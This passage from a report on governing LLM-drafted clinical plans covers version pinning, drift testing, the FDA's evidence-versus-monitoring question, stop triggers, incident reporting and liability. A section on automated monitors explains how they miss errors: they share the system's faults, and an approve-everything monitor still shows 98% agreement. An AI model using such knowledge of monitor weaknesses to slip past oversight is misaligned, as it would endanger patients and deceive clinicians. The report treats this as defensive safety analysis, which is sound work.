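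Version pinning keeps a product on one named version of its model until the provider chooses another. This prevents unannounced changes to the model, but the provider can still alter the standing instructions or the guidance library, so the clinic should ask it to pin those too. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, and a clinic that learns of this a week beforehand will have to choose between an untested model and none. A contract could require 90 days' notice and let the old and new versions run side by side during that time.

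The clinic should also check that the supplier keeps its promise. Innolitics suggests running a fixed set of test cases every night to catch a supplier that changes the model without notice. But a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the urgent-care clinic runs 200 cases each night, and ordinary variation changes the first diagnosis in ten of them on average. If the clinic investigates whenever 20 or more change, chance will cause about one investigation a year. An update that altered 15% of the diagnoses would trigger an investigation on the first night about 98% of the time. The test cannot show whether the new answers are worse, and it will miss any change that affects only conditions outside the 200 cases.

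After a known update, the provider should repeat the pre-launch tests, and the clinic should repeat those that depend on its own records and staff. An update that makes the model more accurate can still make clinicians' review less effective. For example, if the model's drafts sound more confident, clinicians may stop questioning doubtful ones.

Regulators can approve some changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer may include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

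These plans work well for the manufacturer's own changes, such as UpDoc's higher dose limits. They are harder to write for a replacement model that does not exist yet, because the manufacturer can specify the tests but not what will change. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance may drift without one. The FDA is asking how to handle changes that a model developer starts, but has not decided.

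The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information for device makers to refer to. Innolitics reports that the file could include training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The file would help the FDA more than clinics, which would not see it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

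### Automated monitors and the pace of deployment

Physicians cannot read every draft a second time, so software will have to do some of the monitoring. The FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could take on part of it. The most obvious benefit is that a monitor can check all 1,000 of the urgent-care service's weekly plans, including those signed overnight, and report a cluster of similar omissions the same day.

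A review in Nature by Clusmann and colleagues, summarised in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), recommends continuous monitoring by local teams and central units that detect incidents across institutions. Like the pooled reports in the earlier example of twenty sites, central units could reveal a fault that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise.

The main objection to automated monitors is that they may share the system's faults. Using another company's model reduces this risk, as it does for a second model that checks drafts, but does not help with faults in the data. If the laboratory feed fails and an abnormal result never reaches the record, neither model will detect a problem with the plan.

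High agreement with clinicians is also weak evidence that a monitor works. Innolitics describes having engineers and radiologists audit an automated grader against an acceptance rate above 95%. But if 2% of plans are seriously wrong, a monitor that approves every plan matches a perfect reviewer 98% of the time without catching any of the errors. The clinic should instead test how many of the system's actual past errors the monitor catches, and have physicians keep reviewing a random sample of the plans it passes. Rule-based checks, such as a count of chest-pain plans without a heart tracing, are narrower but do not depend on a model's judgement.

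Clusmann and colleagues found that hospitals are adopting language models faster than they are building systems to oversee them. Hospitals could slow deployment until monitoring catches up. The urgent-care clinic, for example, could provide drafts for only 100 of its 1,000 weekly patients.

If the system works, deploying it more slowly leaves patients exposed to errors it could have prevented. On the assumed figures, clinicians make serious errors in 4% of cases without drafts and about 2% with them, so withholding drafts from 900 patients a week would lead to about 18 more serious errors a week. If a faulty update raised the rate with drafts to 8%, withholding them would prevent about 36 serious errors a week. A clinic that has measured the benefit therefore has a good reason to expand, but one that has measured neither the benefit nor the error rate cannot know whether drafts are reducing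 or increasing errors, and should wait. The Kenyan trial found better decisions but no clear improvement in patients' outcomes, which suggests that clinics should not assume the benefit.

### Trading evidence before approval for monitoring afterwards

The FDA's discussion paper also raises the question of whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after launch. Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift.

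Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before approval for monitoring after launch. It argues that a study before approval measures one version in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells services to companies that would save money under this policy, but its point about versions is sound, because a large trial of one model provides little evidence about the model that replaces it six months later.

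Supporters could add that the present system already requires little evidence before approval. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers examined 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The researchers drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to register prospective trials for all Class II and III AI devices before clearance. If there is already this little evidence, reducing it further would leave monitoring as almost the only safeguard.

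The first argument against the exchange is that patients are treated before the monitoring detects a problem. In the earlier table, a clinic that reviews 130 plans a week and waits two weeks for outcomes has given 100 additional patients a seriously wrong plan by the time the alarm is raised. A study before approval also exposes patients to risk, but they have consented, a board watches the results, and the number of patients is limited.

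There are also doubts about who would do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be overly burdensome and pointed to disparities between hospitals, 24x7 reports. If manufacturers do the monitoring, the FDA may depend on them to report their own failures. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

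The FDA may also be slow to use the exchange. Lenz says that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

The exchange is most defensible where mistakes are minor and show up quickly. A wrong acne cream causes redness within days, and the patient can stop using it. The exchange is much less defensible for a stroke function, where a single error can cause irreversible harm and errors are too rare for one clinic to measure their rate. In both cases, the FDA would need to make monitoring a condition of approval and be able to suspend the product if the company stopped monitoring. Covington reads the paper only as a sign that the agency may be open to the idea.

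The exchange would not help with software outside device regulation, for which neither evidence before launch nor monitoring afterwards is required. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, argue that the FDA's looser guidance on decision support makes research after deployment more necessary. The American Hospital Association, however, asked the FDA not to extend new evaluation standards to excluded software. An American clinic would therefore have to arrange monitoring of the urgent-care system's routine drafts itself or require it by contract.

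### A stop procedure for the urgent-care service

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. The clinic should decide in advance which results will make it stop using the system, because arguing about whether the evidence is good enough could take longer than the review that produced it. The numbers below are assumptions.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The version in the log is not the approved one | Stop all drafts |
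| A patient dies or suffers serious harm after a plan that used a draft | Stop drafts for that complaint until a physician has reviewed the case |
| Clinicians report the same serious omission three times in a week | Stop drafts for that complaint |
| At least 20 of the 200 nightly test cases get a new first diagnosis | Have a physician check the changes before the clinic opens |
| Reviewers find 13 or more serious errors in 390 signed plans | Limit drafts to minor complaints and look for a common cause |
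| Clinicians catch fewer than half of the last 100 planted errors | Cut the number of drafts so that each gets more review time |

Any clinician can refuse to use an AI draft, and the senior clinician on each shift can switch off drafts for the whole service without asking a manager or the provider. Restarting needs the agreement of the named clinical owner and a safety officer who is not responsible for the clinic's waiting times. Stopping should be the easier decision because an unnecessary stop slows work for a few hours, while an unnecessary delay in stopping could lead to a patient's death.

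If the fault began with an update, the clinic can replace the stopped system with its previous version, as long as the provider still supports that version and the logs show that it did not have the same fault. Otherwise, staff return to ordinary care under the outage plan. Before anyone changes the software, the clinic and the provider must save the logs and the faulty version, or nobody will be able to reproduce the error.

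A clinic can use its version log to trace patients affected by a faulty update. Suppose an update on 1 March makes the model omit clot-risk assessments, and clinicians notice on 15 March. The log lists 2,000 patients whose cases the updated model handled, of whom 200 reported chest pain. Ordinary software finds that 50 of those 200 have no recorded clot-risk assessment. A clinician reads those 50 records the same day and calls the patients with a fast pulse or low oxygen first. The clinic should not use the faulty model to choose which patients to call. It should also check a random sample of the 1,800 patients with no recorded chest pain, because a patient with a clot may have typed "tired" instead of "chest pain".

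**Telling patients.** The caller should explain what the clinic missed, what symptoms to look for and where to go for an assessment, even if the investigation has not yet established the cause. The call may be the first time the patient hears about the AI. In a Patients Association survey reported in Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), only 10% of patients had been told that AI was used in their care. These calls will be much easier if the clinic tells patients at check-in that it uses AI.

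Before the clinic restarts the system, the provider has to explain the fault and show that the corrected version handles the cases that failed. The clinic then repeats its benchmarks, runs the new version in shadow deployment for a week, and restarts it for minor complaints first. For the next month, the clinic reviews three times as many plans as usual. If nobody can find the cause of the fault, the clinic should leave the system switched off for the affected complaints, even if the new version passes every test.

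### Reporting incidents

Clinics that use the same product do not learn of a problem from another clinic's internal investigation, so device law requires reports, mainly from manufacturers.

Under the MDR, a serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. A near miss can therefore qualify. Indirect harm also counts, so a wrong draft can qualify even though a clinician signed it. The United States requires reports when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers there must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again.

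| Report | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, death | Within 10 days | Within 30 days |
| Manufacturer, other serious incident | Within 15 days, or 10 for an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Within 30 days |
| Manufacturer, urgent public danger | Within 2 days | Within 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |
| Hospital | National law decides whether it must report to the authority | Within 10 working days: deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer |

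The reporting periods are maximums and start when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event. In the EU, the manufacturer must report as soon as it finds a reasonable possibility that its device was involved, without waiting for proof.

From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals to report serious incidents. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that a hospital that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports under the Act to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so physical harm will still be reported mainly under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

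American rules leave larger gaps. The hospital's reporting duty does not apply to physicians' offices, and whether an urgent-care clinic counts as one depends on how it operates. The duty also covers only devices, so if the urgent-care system's routine drafts fall outside device regulation, neither the provider nor the clinic has to report a death to the FDA under these rules. The clinic can still report voluntarily, and its contract should require the provider to tell every other customer about a serious fault.

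Many incidents will probably go unreported even where the law applies. If a clinician signs a faulty AI-written draft and a patient with a clot goes home, the clinic may record a clinical error and never ask whether the AI product contributed. Adding a checkbox to the incident form for plans that began as AI drafts would prevent some of this underreporting.

### Who may be liable

A harmed patient may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, and sometimes all three. In most countries the clinician is liable for negligence, which means failing to act as a reasonably competent clinician would. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as choosing an unsuitable system or ignoring warnings about it. Courts have decided very few cases about language models in medicine, so it is uncertain how they will apply these rules.

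Claims against the manufacturer depend on product liability law. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes several changes that matter for a reasoning model:

- Software, including AI, is expressly a product, and its manufacturer is liable for a defect even without negligence.
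- The manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the patient presents a plausible claim, and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true.
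- The manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because somebody else also contributed to the harm.

Under the last rule, if the urgent-care model omits a clot-risk assessment and the clinician fails to notice, the provider cannot reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the clinician's signature. The provider may still try to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law.

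To prove a defect, the patient must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer alone is not enough. A model that misses one clot in 50 might be safe enough if good physicians miss as many. The provider's instructions, measured error rates and compliance with safety law would be relevant. A hospital that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, which is another reason for caution about turning a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool.

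In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software alone counts as a product. Federal law blocks many claims about devices with premarket approval, but generally not claims about devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Cognizant cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. In an outside study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Hospitals had adopted it as decision support without FDA clearance, so their own governance was the only safeguard for patients against this weakness.

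Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI can increase a clinician's legal risk. In a randomised study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025), members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, just over half sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI, about half if the AI had missed it too, and nearly three quarters if the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that physicians were blamed less if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to depart from standard care gave them no similar protection.

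Participants in these studies read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages are not predictions about trials. The results are still worrying, because a clinician who expects much more blame for overruling a correct draft than for approving a wrong one has a personal reason to approve. Recording a short clinical reason for each important disagreement gives the clinician some protection and the clinic useful data.

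### Blame without the means to prevent error

Many critics argue that human review makes clinicians responsible for errors they have little realistic chance of catching. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a viewpoint in The Lancet by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often make oversight "symbolic rather than substantive". ai@cam (2026), a Cambridge University programme, warns that a person can remain responsible in name for a decision the system has already shaped or settled.

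The complaint is strongest when the clinician had no way to detect the fault. A clinician who signs a draft in three minutes cannot know that last night's update removed a warning, or that the laboratory feed dropped a result. The complaint is weaker when the clinician did not look at an oxygen level of 93% in the record in front of them. Both kinds of error will occur in the same clinic, and no one can tell them apart from the signature alone.

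The records described above show what the clinician could see, how much time the rota allowed for review and whether other clinicians missed the same error. If clinicians in the urgent-care service catch only 35% of planted errors at three minutes per draft, a patient's lawyer could use that figure to argue that the clinic knew its review was inadequate. Some managers may therefore prefer not to measure the catch rate. Failing to measure it would be a poor defence, because the review would be just as weak and the clinic would have lost its best chance to correct it before a patient came to harm.

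Contracts can also assign responsibility to the party that has control. The provider could agree to compensate the clinic for harm from unannounced updates, and the clinic could promise its clinicians legal support if they followed its review procedure. Neither promise limits the patient's right to sue. A provider that insists on holding the clinician solely responsible for every output should have to explain how the clinician could detect the model's mistakes with the information and time available.
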